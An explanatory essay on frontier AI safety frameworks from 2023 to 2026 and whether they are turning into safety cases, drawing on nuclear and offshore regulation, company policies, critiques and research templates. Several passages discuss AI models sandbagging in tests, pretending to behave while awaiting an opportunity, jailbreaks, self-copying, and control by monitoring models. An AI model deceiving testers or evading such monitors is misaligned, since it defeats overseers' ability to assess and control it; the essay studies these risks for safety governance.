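# Frontier AI safety frameworks as first drafts of safety cases: the promise and the record, 2023 to 2026

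## Safety frameworks, safety cases and the claim that the first will become the second

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's policy for handling the severe risks that the most capable AI models it builds might create. The company names the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and says what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

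At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The number more than doubled that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's scorecard, reports that five leading companies now have fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lack independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

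Nearly all frameworks share a core, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) divides into two parts. First, the developer sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of ability at which a model would be too dangerous to build or release without extra protection. Second, the developer commits to adding that protection if a model reaches the threshold, or to holding back if the protection looks inadequate. People in the field call this an if-then commitment.

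A typical threshold, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models Anthropic promises filters for dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security controls. The threshold uses a model's ability as a proxy for risk. The company tests whether the model could help with an attack and treats a positive result as a warning, but nobody has measured the chance that a customer will actually commit one.

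### What a safety case is

A safety case is older and narrower than a safety framework. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one particular system is safe enough to use in one particular setting. A company with one framework and ten models would therefore need roughly ten safety cases. Under the British Ministry of Defence's standard definition, the argument must provide a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, adopts this definition for AI.

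*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what a safety case for an AI model would look like. It divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrates each part with an invented example.

The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In the example, the system is a language model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Anyone with a free online account can use it, and a second AI monitors for misuse and alerts staff. The scope also covers about a year of improvement from better prompting and tools, and some further training, after which the developer has to write a new case.

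The objective defines "safe enough", in this example as a yearly probability below one in ten million that the model causes an event killing a thousand people or more. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that, if all true, establish it. The example relies on the inability argument that the model could not do harm on that scale even if it tried, because it lacks every ability on a list of dangerous ones. Evidence is any observable fact that supports those claims, such as test results and the script that produced them, a report from outsiders who tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, a record of how experts chose the list of abilities, or a forecast of how much the model may improve after release.

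Buhl and colleagues do not claim that the example would convince anyone. Its weakest part is the one-in-ten-million figure because, as Pistillo points out, nobody can yet put a reliable number on confidence in an AI system's safety. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use objectives stated in words instead, or capability thresholds as a proxy.

Even so, a safety case requires more than a list of completed tests. It has to reach a conclusion about what the system will do, so a developer could run every test that experts recommend and still not have one. The developer also bears the burden of proof, because the system is assumed to be unsafe until shown otherwise.

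Engineers mostly use safety cases for go/no-go decisions, such as whether to build, buy, license or release something. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker. This may be a board of directors or, in some industries, a regulator that also reviews the case.

### From British reactors to oil platforms

Safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. In 1957 a reactor that made plutonium at Windscale caught fire, and the accident led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965. Under an act of that year, every nuclear plant needs a licence before it can operate, and one of the standard licence conditions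 is an adequate safety case.

Other industries adopted safety cases later, usually after fatal accidents. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) gives the regulator's account. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the expert committee that followed proposed a new strategy for hazardous sites. Its ideas shaped a European directive after the 1976 Seveso disaster in Italy, and from 1984 British manufacturers handling dangerous substances had to write down what could go wrong at their plants and what they had done about it. Offshore oil and gas still faced no such requirement in 1988, when 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and Britain and Australia introduced them offshore. The railway, defence, aerospace and self-driving car industries now use them too, and Feakins and colleagues add healthcare and high-rise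 buildings.

According to Wilkinson, most of the benefit of a safety case comes from writing it. While preparing the case for a platform from the 1970s, one operator noticed long stretches of pressure relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent some £6 million fixing the problem. But Wilkinson also says that operators do this work honestly because they know a competent and independent regulator will read the result and can forbid the activity if the case is bad. An accepted case has legal force, and an operator who departs from it commits an offence.

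Safety cases are still fallible. Wilkinson reports that inspectors sometimes find poor installations with flattering safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for British nuclear inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), has an appendix on the failings of the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. A framework that grew into a safety case would meet a higher standard than frameworks meet today, but it would not prove that the model was safe.

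### The objection, and the reply that it is early days

Safety engineers object that AI developers and researchers use the term "safety case" without following the practice it refers to. As Feakins and colleagues describe it, developers and researchers justify a finished model at launch by citing tests that found nothing bad. Aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and testing is one of many steps.

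The usual reply is that these frameworks are first drafts. One of the people who devised such policies in 2023, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own, always thought of the original as a "v1" that would go through many revisions. Anthropic makes the same point in the policy itself: "We have always intended for our RSP to be a living document." The company has kept revising it. Version 3.4, from July 2026, is the ninth since 2023.

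That is true, but a company can revise a document for years without bringing it any closer to a safety case. The reply answers the engineers' objection only if the revisions are moving the document toward one.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that frameworks should expressly incorporate safety cases. A developer would commit to writing one at set points, at least before developing a model further, before using it inside the company and before releasing it. The developer could also commit to going no further until the case showed the system to be safe. Pistillo thinks frameworks already contain the beginnings of this, since a developer who releases a model because it crossed no threshold is implicitly making an inability argument. The AI Security Institute noted in 2024 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included something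 like a safety case in their plans for more capable models.

Buhl and colleagues explain how a framework could form the basis of a safety case. The central argument might be that the model crosses none of the framework's thresholds, or that the developer has put in place all the protections it promised. But showing that the developer followed its framework is not enough, because the framework itself needs justifying.

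Suppose a company promises extra protection for any model that can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. It tests a new model, finds that the model can't, and releases it. The company has kept its promise, but whether the release was safe depends on whether the threshold was in the right place, how much harm a model just below it could do, and whether the framework left out some other danger. The company would have to answer these questions in a safety case, but it can comply with its own framework without considering them.

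On this account, safety cases would serve three purposes within a framework. They would document that the developer had followed its policy for a given system. They would supply the missing justification by making hidden assumptions explicit, above all the assumption that a model below the thresholds poses no unacceptable risk. They would also give the developer more flexibility. Nobody knows today which safeguards will suit the models developed in a few years, so a company could promise safeguards sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, rather than a specific measure, and use a safety case to show that they are sufficient.

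The flexibility deserves some suspicion. Outsiders with the right access can check whether a company is running a particular filter, but whether its measures are "sufficient" is a judgement, made by a company with a product to sell. Replacing the specific promise with the general one improves safety only if the argument is good and someone outside the company confirms that it is. Buhl and colleagues call a capable review body essential because, in other industries, error and confirmation bias have spoiled safety cases that lacked one.

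According to the reply, as developers revise their frameworks, they will come to require an argument of this kind for each frontier system. Outsiders will check the argument, and the decision to go ahead will depend on it. The framework itself would remain a company-wide policy, so strictly speaking it would not turn into a safety case. Developers would still need it to decide in advance what to do about abilities that no model has yet.

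It would be unfair to demand the finished article. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, write for the AI Security Institute, about as friendly a source as the idea has, and they say outright that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Some critics doubt that anyone will in time. Pistillo cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance that companies will manage high-assurance safety cases below 20 percent and thinks them unlikely to pause if they fail. But a first draft should at least get closer to the final version as it goes through revisions, and five questions are enough to tell whether it has:

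1. Is there a stated scope and safety objective for each system?
2. Is there an argument from the evidence to that objective?
3. Does an independent party review the argument?
4. Does the decision to proceed depend on it?
5. Does the developer keep it up through the system's life?

A framework alone cannot answer the question about scope because it covers every model the company makes, so the answer has to come from documents about particular systems. The requirement for an objective is easier to meet, since a capability threshold is enough for an early attempt.

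A table of test results falls short of the argument a safety case needs, though perhaps not by much. Buhl and colleagues think the reports developers already publish with new models arguably contain inability arguments. The deciding factor is whether the developer has written down the steps of the argument, so that a reader can find a weak one.

Independent review means that an outsider judges whether the whole argument is sound. An outsider who only tests the model supplies useful evidence for the argument but does not review it. Buhl and colleagues would accept internal review at first and treat outside review as a goal for a mature system, so a "no" on this criterion was a less serious shortcoming in 2024 than it is in late 2026.

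It is hardest for outsiders to establish whether the decision to release a model depends on its safety case. A British nuclear operator without an adequate safety case breaches its licence. For a company regulating itself, the nearest equivalent is a public commitment not to release a model until its case has passed review, which Buhl and colleagues recommended for future generations of models. Without a commitment of this kind, a safety case may be no more than a well-written account of a decision that management had already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

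The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a plant to have a valid safety case at each stage of its life, from early design to decommissioning. Buhl and colleagues want something similar for AI. The developer would sketch the case while planning the training run, then check it against events after release. For example, if the case assumes that the model refuses a certain share of dangerous requests, the developer should measure the actual share. It should also revise the case when someone finds a new jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Feakins and colleagues consider maintaining the case throughout the system's life the most important requirement, and a developer that starts writing in the week before launch does not meet it.

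## 2023 to mid-2024: the first policies and what they promised to become

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals. It advised Anthropic on the first policy, published on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out a general version for any developer to adopt.

METR wanted developers to decide, before they had a dangerous model, which test results would make it unsafe to continue and what protections would make it safe again. It also wanted them to work out how they would spot the warning signs in time, whether they would stop if the protections were late, and how outsiders could check that they were keeping their word.

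METR's best guess was that if a language model could walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, nobody, including the company's own staff, should be able to get that help from it. Nobody should be able to steal its weights (the numbers that make up the model) either, because a thief could run it without the company's safeguards. METR thought a developer that couldn't prevent misuse shouldn't let anyone use the model, even in-house. If the developer couldn't prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved. For an AI that might cause human extinction, METR thought adequate protection could take a long and unpredictable time, and suggested that a company might commit to an indefinite pause.

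METR made the commitments conditional to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who thought AI could be catastrophic would get a promise to stop if the danger appeared, and those who thought the worry was overblown would lose little if it never did. METR said this would work only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". It also admitted that the science of such tests was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the warning signs without constant false alarms.

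METR never thought voluntary policies would be enough. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonable policy within months, and that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies. It also hoped that regulators could eventually draw on practices companies had already tried, and hire the people who had run them. It expected outsiders to want stricter standards than companies would set for themselves. A month after publication, METR edited the page because readers worried that it seemed to offer these policies as a substitute for regulation.

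### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) modelled version 1.0 of its policy loosely on the American biosafety levels, under which laboratories handle more dangerous germs with stricter precautions. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

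A model could reach ASL-3 either by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or by showing early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. To test for the second, Anthropic listed sample tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as building a fake version of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

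Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months, to catch improvements from further training and better tools. It also promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train the model without any improvements in technique, so a more efficient training method counts as more compute.

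The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of danger. A model just below the warning line at one test would have at most four times the effective compute by the next, so it would still be below the danger line, with a factor of 1.5 to spare while staff ran the tests. But the sixfold buffer is only useful if somebody can tell how far a given test score is from danger. Anthropic later conceded that its tests in one area weren't explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Its policy page still lists this among several small lapses (Anthropic, 2026).

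The ASL-3 safeguards had separate deadlines. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Before letting anyone use it, the company had to show that world-class experts had attacked the safeguards, probably for dozens of hours per topic, and failed to get information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. This was stricter than a promise to run tests, because a bad result would block the release.

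If a test gave a warning before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could resume after writing a better one and updating the policy. Otherwise it would wait until it had defined the next safety level and put the security in place. If the model had already surpassed the next safety level, staff would lock down the weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

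The company's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could choose some of the directors. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to both every quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy.

Anthropic's guess about what ASL-4 would require comes closest to a safety case. The company thought it would need an "affirmative case" that models at that level would not, of their own accord, try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. External audits would support the claim that the safeguards were in place. Anthropic warned that these ideas would probably change a lot, but it firmly promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

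The claim that these policies were first drafts dates back to 2023. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) called the commitments "our current best guess, and an early iteration", and compared them to the testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale, where the goal is to "rigorously demonstrate the safety of a product". In its *Policy Recap Q4 2023*, the company said it hoped the policy would be "a prototype for potential regulatory approaches".

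### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2023) published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December and called it a "living document" three times in the opening pages. The framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each area. For example, a model that let anyone who had taken an introductory biology course create a biological threat would rate "high", and one that let anyone at all create a known threat would rate "critical".

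OpenAI would rate each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. If safeguards were late, release or development would have to wait, except for work to make the model safer. A "high" rating before safeguards would also require tighter security against theft. The company planned to test as often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubled, a more frequent schedule than Anthropic's.

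At OpenAI, a technical team would run the tests and report to a Safety Advisory Group, which would make a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who would decide. Leadership could act without the advisory group, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI also promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its ratings and safeguards by repeating the tests or reviewing the methods. But OpenAI kept control of when its audits took place, leaving this to the advisory group, the company's leadership and the board.

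Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) appeared the following May and was the most tentative of the three. Google DeepMind called it "exploratory" and aimed to have it working by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to materialise. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, covered autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research. A model would reach one of these levels if it could make AI research at a leading laboratory go about three times faster. The company was "aiming" to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training.

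Google DeepMind's framework described five levels of security and four levels of protection for models in use, but left for future work which threshold called for which level. If safeguards were late, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests, to make sure no model reached a threshold unprotected. The framework did not name the person who would decide. The company said only that it would "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties".

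Google DeepMind did use the words "safety case". At its second-highest level of protection, the company would use a safety case to set a target for how well the safeguards had to work, and would release the model only after showing that they met it. The release decision would therefore depend on an argument. But that argument concerned only safeguards against misuse, and the framework did not yet require the company to write a safety case, because no threshold called for that level of protection.

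The Seoul summit followed within days. There, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Seoul turned a practice of three companies into an expectation for the industry, but the frameworks still differed. Of the twelve policies METR counted by December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development.

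### Escape clauses

A company that stops while its rivals carry on may only give them the lead. METR recognized this problem from the start and proposed an escape clause. A developer could keep going if it believed that the risk from other companies' models was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was invoking the clause, that its own work was no longer safe and that the danger was immediate.

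Anthropic's version was much narrower. It let Anthropic loosen the restrictions in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI itself would help with the defence. Competition from an American company with a better product and laxer safeguards would not clearly have met that standard. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

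In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic likewise said it would compare the danger from its models with the danger in a world that had search engines and textbooks but not other companies' language models. It wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

OpenAI and Google DeepMind included no clause about reckless rivals in their first versions. They hardly needed one, since a company can always amend its own policy. OpenAI's leadership could change its framework through the same process it used for other safety decisions, and Anthropic's board could change Anthropic's. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental", but that did not bind the board. The power to amend mattered far more than the wording of the escape clause, since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 by rewriting the policy.

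### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

In 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR frame the original proposal and later led Anthropic's rewrite, gave three goals for these policies. They were supposed to put pressure on companies to build safeguards in time, because missing a standard they had set themselves would be embarrassing. They would also let companies try out practices that regulators could later require, and help people reach a shared understanding of the risks. By his account, a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal, and he regretted that so many people saw the policy as Anthropic binding itself in advance.

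His writing from the time mostly supports this. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," but he meant a global pause backed by regulation. He liked these policies because people who disagreed about AI might still agree that some conditions would justify a pause, and that agreement would make good regulation easier to pass. He also thought such regulation would be very hard to design, so somebody should make a first attempt and learn from the mistakes. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.

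Many readers believed that Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary, and the company's statements supported that reading. The policy said, in bold type, that "we commit to pause the scaling" of models whenever the company's safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's call for such policies, described the measures as ones "that we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pause perhaps their most notable aspect. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, titled his defence of the idea *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). A year later Anthropic was still calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. One critic of Anthropic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which its employees had said that the policy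 bound the company.

Karnofsky is probably right about what he and METR hoped to achieve, but readers understood Anthropic's policy correctly. It did not make the pause depend on other companies pausing too, and its escape clause was too narrow to add that condition. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression readers got. Anthropic said repeatedly that the details would change, but anyone who read the policy in 2023 had little reason to expect the promise to stop to change as well.

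### The case that this was risk management done wrong

Simeon Campos wrote the most thorough early criticism, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies, and several months studying the safety rules of other dangerous industries. He compared METR's proposal with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk that he himself considered weak.

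In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each thing is, and makes changes until the total risk falls below the limit. These policies instead began with a few dangerous abilities and put no numbers on the risk. For instance, Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that it makes a huge difference whether this means one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below one in a thousand.

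He had the same trouble with a threshold METR had proposed for biological weapons, under which a model would count as dangerous if it let most people with a life sciences degree do what now takes a specialised doctorate. Without a stated limit on risk, nobody can say whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could.

Campos answered the objection that nobody knows how to calculate such numbers for AI by pointing to nuclear engineers, who started estimating the odds of rare accidents in the 1970s, when they understood them badly, and got better with practice. American regulators now require that a reactor design be expected to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. He conceded that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large language model, but he thought this counted against building the model. In his view, a developer that failed to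 measure the risk had failed to show that its model was safe, and a safety case reviewer would reach the same conclusion.

(Campos also asked forecasters and researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and got answers of up to 5 percent. These were casual guesses from people around him, and not much should rest on them.)

He called METR's escape clause the "white knight clause" and said it nullified the commitments, because every company believes it is one of the good guys. He was glad Anthropic had adopted only a weaker form of it.

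Other critics reached similar conclusions. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a 2023 review of the policies companies submitted for a British summit that autumn, judged none of them "close to adequate" and criticized the government for not requesting independent risk assessments. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and called for verifiable risk thresholds. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Mowshowitz (2023) thought that Anthropic had something approaching a policy for releasing models responsibly, but that no company had one for deciding which models to train.

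Defenders conceded much of this. The fullest reply came from Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the original idea. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he guessed that a very good policy, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold, which he said would still leave a lot of risk. He agreed that "responsible" might be the wrong word for a company that imposed a 1 percent chance of extinction on everyone else. But he denied that the policies would get in the way of something better. In his experience, people who discussed voluntary policies were choosing between those and doing less, and he thought a company's published policy gave outsiders something definite to attack. A commenter under Campos's post said that the policies were of course insufficient, but that the real disagreement was over whether they would make good regulation easier or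 harder to get.

Campos expected companies to push a weak version on policymakers, who would struggle to tell it from a strong one. He was equally sceptical of the promise to start modestly and raise standards later, and asked for evidence of that happening within five years "in any field or industry". His own example was aviation, where raising standards took decades and many crashes.

Christiano was more hopeful and suggested specific improvements to Anthropic's policy. He wanted tests more clearly related to risk, proper audits of the company's security, and effective independent oversight of changes to the policy. At the time, Anthropic could change the policy as long as the board approved the change and the company published it. He also asked for more detail on ASL-4. If it was too early for that, he wanted Anthropic to explain how it would decide whether a given set of tests and safeguards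 was good enough, which is the decision a safety case is meant to inform.

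## 2024 and early 2025: researchers sketch safety cases for frontier models

In 2023 Anthropic guessed that its most capable future models would need an "affirmative case", but hardly anyone had spelled out what one would contain. In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues made the first long attempt in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. Several groups then wrote parts of a case in detail, usually for an imaginary model. They called the results sketches or templates and were open about how much was missing.

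### Four reasons to think a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, which they explained with a robber and a diamond. The diamond might be safe because the robber is a baby who can't walk yet (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm says it is safe (deference).

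To make an inability argument, a developer has to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways someone might use the model to do terrible harm. It then designs harmless "proxy tasks" that any model able to carry out those plans could also do. For example, the red team might ask the model basic questions about how people develop biological weapons, because letting it try to build one would be too dangerous. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after training on human demonstrations of them, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the plans either. The developer can add a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks.

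Clymer and colleagues thought developers could already run such tests and get strong evidence from them, but only while models were weak. They believed AI able to automate half the cognitive work in a major economy would probably have some of the listed dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copying itself.

The developer would then need a control argument, which is that the model could do serious harm if unrestricted, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent this. The red team assumes that some users and some copies of the model will follow the best plan available to them, and checks that the restrictions hold. Researchers have written several sketches devoted to control. A later sketch, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), acknowledges that this argument also has a limit, because a red team can't easily claim to have found the best attacks a system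 could make once that system is about as capable as human experts.

A trustworthiness argument is for a model that could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developer intends. Good behaviour in tests doesn't establish this, because users will try far more inputs than testers did, and a rare one might make the model misbehave. Conditions may also change after release, for example when thousands of people start looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues took part of their answer from car design. If each wheel has its own brake, the car still stops when one cable snaps. Similarly, a developer could have two other AI models watch the first, so that all three would have to misbehave at once to cause a disaster. The developer would still have to rule out causes that could affect all three, such as a jailbreak that works on every model, or models that all pretend to behave while waiting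 for an opportunity. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling these out would probably take fundamental research advances.

Finally, AI systems may become so complex that people can't judge their safety. A developer might then defer to AI advisers with better judgment than human regulators, but it would first need to argue that the advisers are trustworthy.

The early frameworks implicitly relied on inability arguments, which stop working as models improve. Buhl and colleagues wrote that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments in 2024, but had no well-established methods for supporting the other kinds, which they would need when the stakes were higher. So if a framework is a first draft, a company can't turn it into a lasting safety case just by writing up the same argument more carefully. It will eventually need a different argument, with evidence that developers did not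 yet know how to collect in 2024.

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example safety arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how strong they could be and how well they would hold up for very powerful AI. None got full marks on all three. The researchers concluded that justifying the safety of AI systems was "still far from a settled science".

Clymer and colleagues also worried that a reviewer who reads only the developer's case may not notice what it leaves out. Charles Haddon-Cave had a similar concern after investigating the loss of the Nimrod, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues wanted to keep the safety case and have outside experts write a risk case as well. The two sides would argue in person, and the decision-maker would read both documents, much as in a trial.

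### A cyber safety case, step by step

The most complete published template was *Safety case template for frontier AI* (November 2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and the British government's AI Safety Institute. They chose an inability argument because it was the simplest kind, and applied it to cyberattacks because researchers understood them relatively well.

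The researchers began with the claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk and divided it into narrower claims until a test could confirm each one. For most of these divisions, they added a side-claim stating what else must be true for the narrower claims to support the broader one. They also listed "defeaters", ways the argument could fail.

The first division is by type of danger, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, or loss of control over the AI. This assumes that the list covers every major danger and that risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. Goemans and colleagues left both assumptions to a fuller safety case and focused on cyberattacks.

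Goemans and colleagues next separated conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders already know, from novel ones. A developer can test only for conventional attacks, so it promises to watch for novel ones after release, revise the safety case when it sees one, and take the model offline in an emergency. This assumes that the developer will notice in time and act. The paper lists two defeaters for this assumption. The harm might come faster than the response, especially if the developer has published the model's weights and can't recall them, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

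They then broke conventional attacks into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks, wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure like the water or power supply. The developer claims that the model can't make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

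The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, on the assumption that a system that can't help with basic attacks can't help with advanced ones either. That assumption is plausible for people, who usually learn the basics first, but less obviously true of AI models, which can fail at simple tasks and succeed at hard ones. Governments also keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may not know which is easiest.

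The developer tests the claim with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The exercises are easy to mark because the model either finds the string or doesn't. But they are evidence about attacks on a power station only if a model that could help with such an attack would also do well at the exercises. A developer in a hurry to launch may be tempted to choose exercises its model is bad at.

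The developer also has to know what score would be worrying. Ideally, it would give the same exercises to real non-experts and apprentices and compare their results. This comparison assumes that study volunteers perform like criminals, who have different motives and constraints. The template also includes a side-claim that if the exercises and the pass mark are both adequate, nothing else about the tests matters. Goemans and colleagues labelled this an assumption and offered no evidence for it.

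The model can take the tests alone, with hints from a person, or as an assistant to a human volunteer. The developer should choose the arrangements that match how attackers would use the model. For example, a skilled attacker might build software that lets the model work on its own, which could be more dangerous than a person typing questions into a chat window.

The argument rests on a test result, such as a score below the apprentice's. That result supports the claims above it only if the testers got the model's best performance. Testers might not try hard enough, so Goemans and colleagues wanted them to keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further changes stopped helping. The model might also be "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly. The researchers assumed, again without evidence, that these were the only important ways to underestimate a model.

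Goemans and colleagues called the template a proof of concept and said that some of its claims could turn out to be false. It covers only an increase in an attacker's skill, so a model that let every apprentice launch a hundred times as many attacks would pass, and one that attacked autonomously might too. They also noted that the template treats each claim as either true or false, although a developer would be more confident of some than others. Small doubts add up, so if an argument depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent.

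Still, because the template sets out every step, a reader can see that most of the weak steps concern whether the tests are relevant to the real world, a problem that a better score wouldn't fix.

### From 300 failures to one in ten million

One numerical safety objective, from Buhl and colleagues, is a one in ten million chance per year of an event with a thousand deaths. To see how far a test result is from such an objective, suppose a developer gives a model a task that stands in for an attack on that scale, and the model fails in all of 300 independent trials.

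If the model's true chance of success in each trial is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1 percent, that is about 5 percent, so a model that succeeds more than 1 percent of the time would fail all 300 trials less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate, which may be zero, though 300 failures can't show that it is.

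One percent is 100,000 times larger than one in ten million. The two numbers also measure different things, since one is a chance per trial and the other a chance per year. To get from one to the other, the developer needs at least two more quantities:

yearly risk ≤ *N* × *p* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of serious attempts people make with the model each year, and *h* is the chance that a success at the task leads to a thousand deaths. If there are ten attempts a year and *p* is 1 percent, *h* has to be below one in a million to meet the objective. The developer can't learn *N* or *h* by running the model. It would have to estimate *N* from what police and intelligence agencies know about attackers, and *h* from everything else an attacker would need, such as materials, skill and luck.

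Even the 1 percent figure applies to real attacks only under further assumptions. The test task must be at least as easy as a real attack. Attackers must get no more out of the model than the testers did, even with tools invented after release, and the model must not have deliberately underperformed in the tests. The trials must also resemble what attackers will do. If the testers tried 300 ordinary prompts, they learned little about a jailbreak that nobody had found yet, which might work almost every time. Finally, the testers must not have left out another route to the same disaster.

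More testing would lower *p* but would not strengthen these assumptions. Assuming the worst about *h*, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a success to meet the objective for one attempt a year, and 300 million for ten. By then the assumptions would be the main source of doubt. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the testers missed a workable route to the attack. That is 10,000 times the objective, so the developer would also have to show that attackers were very unlikely to find the route or succeed with it.

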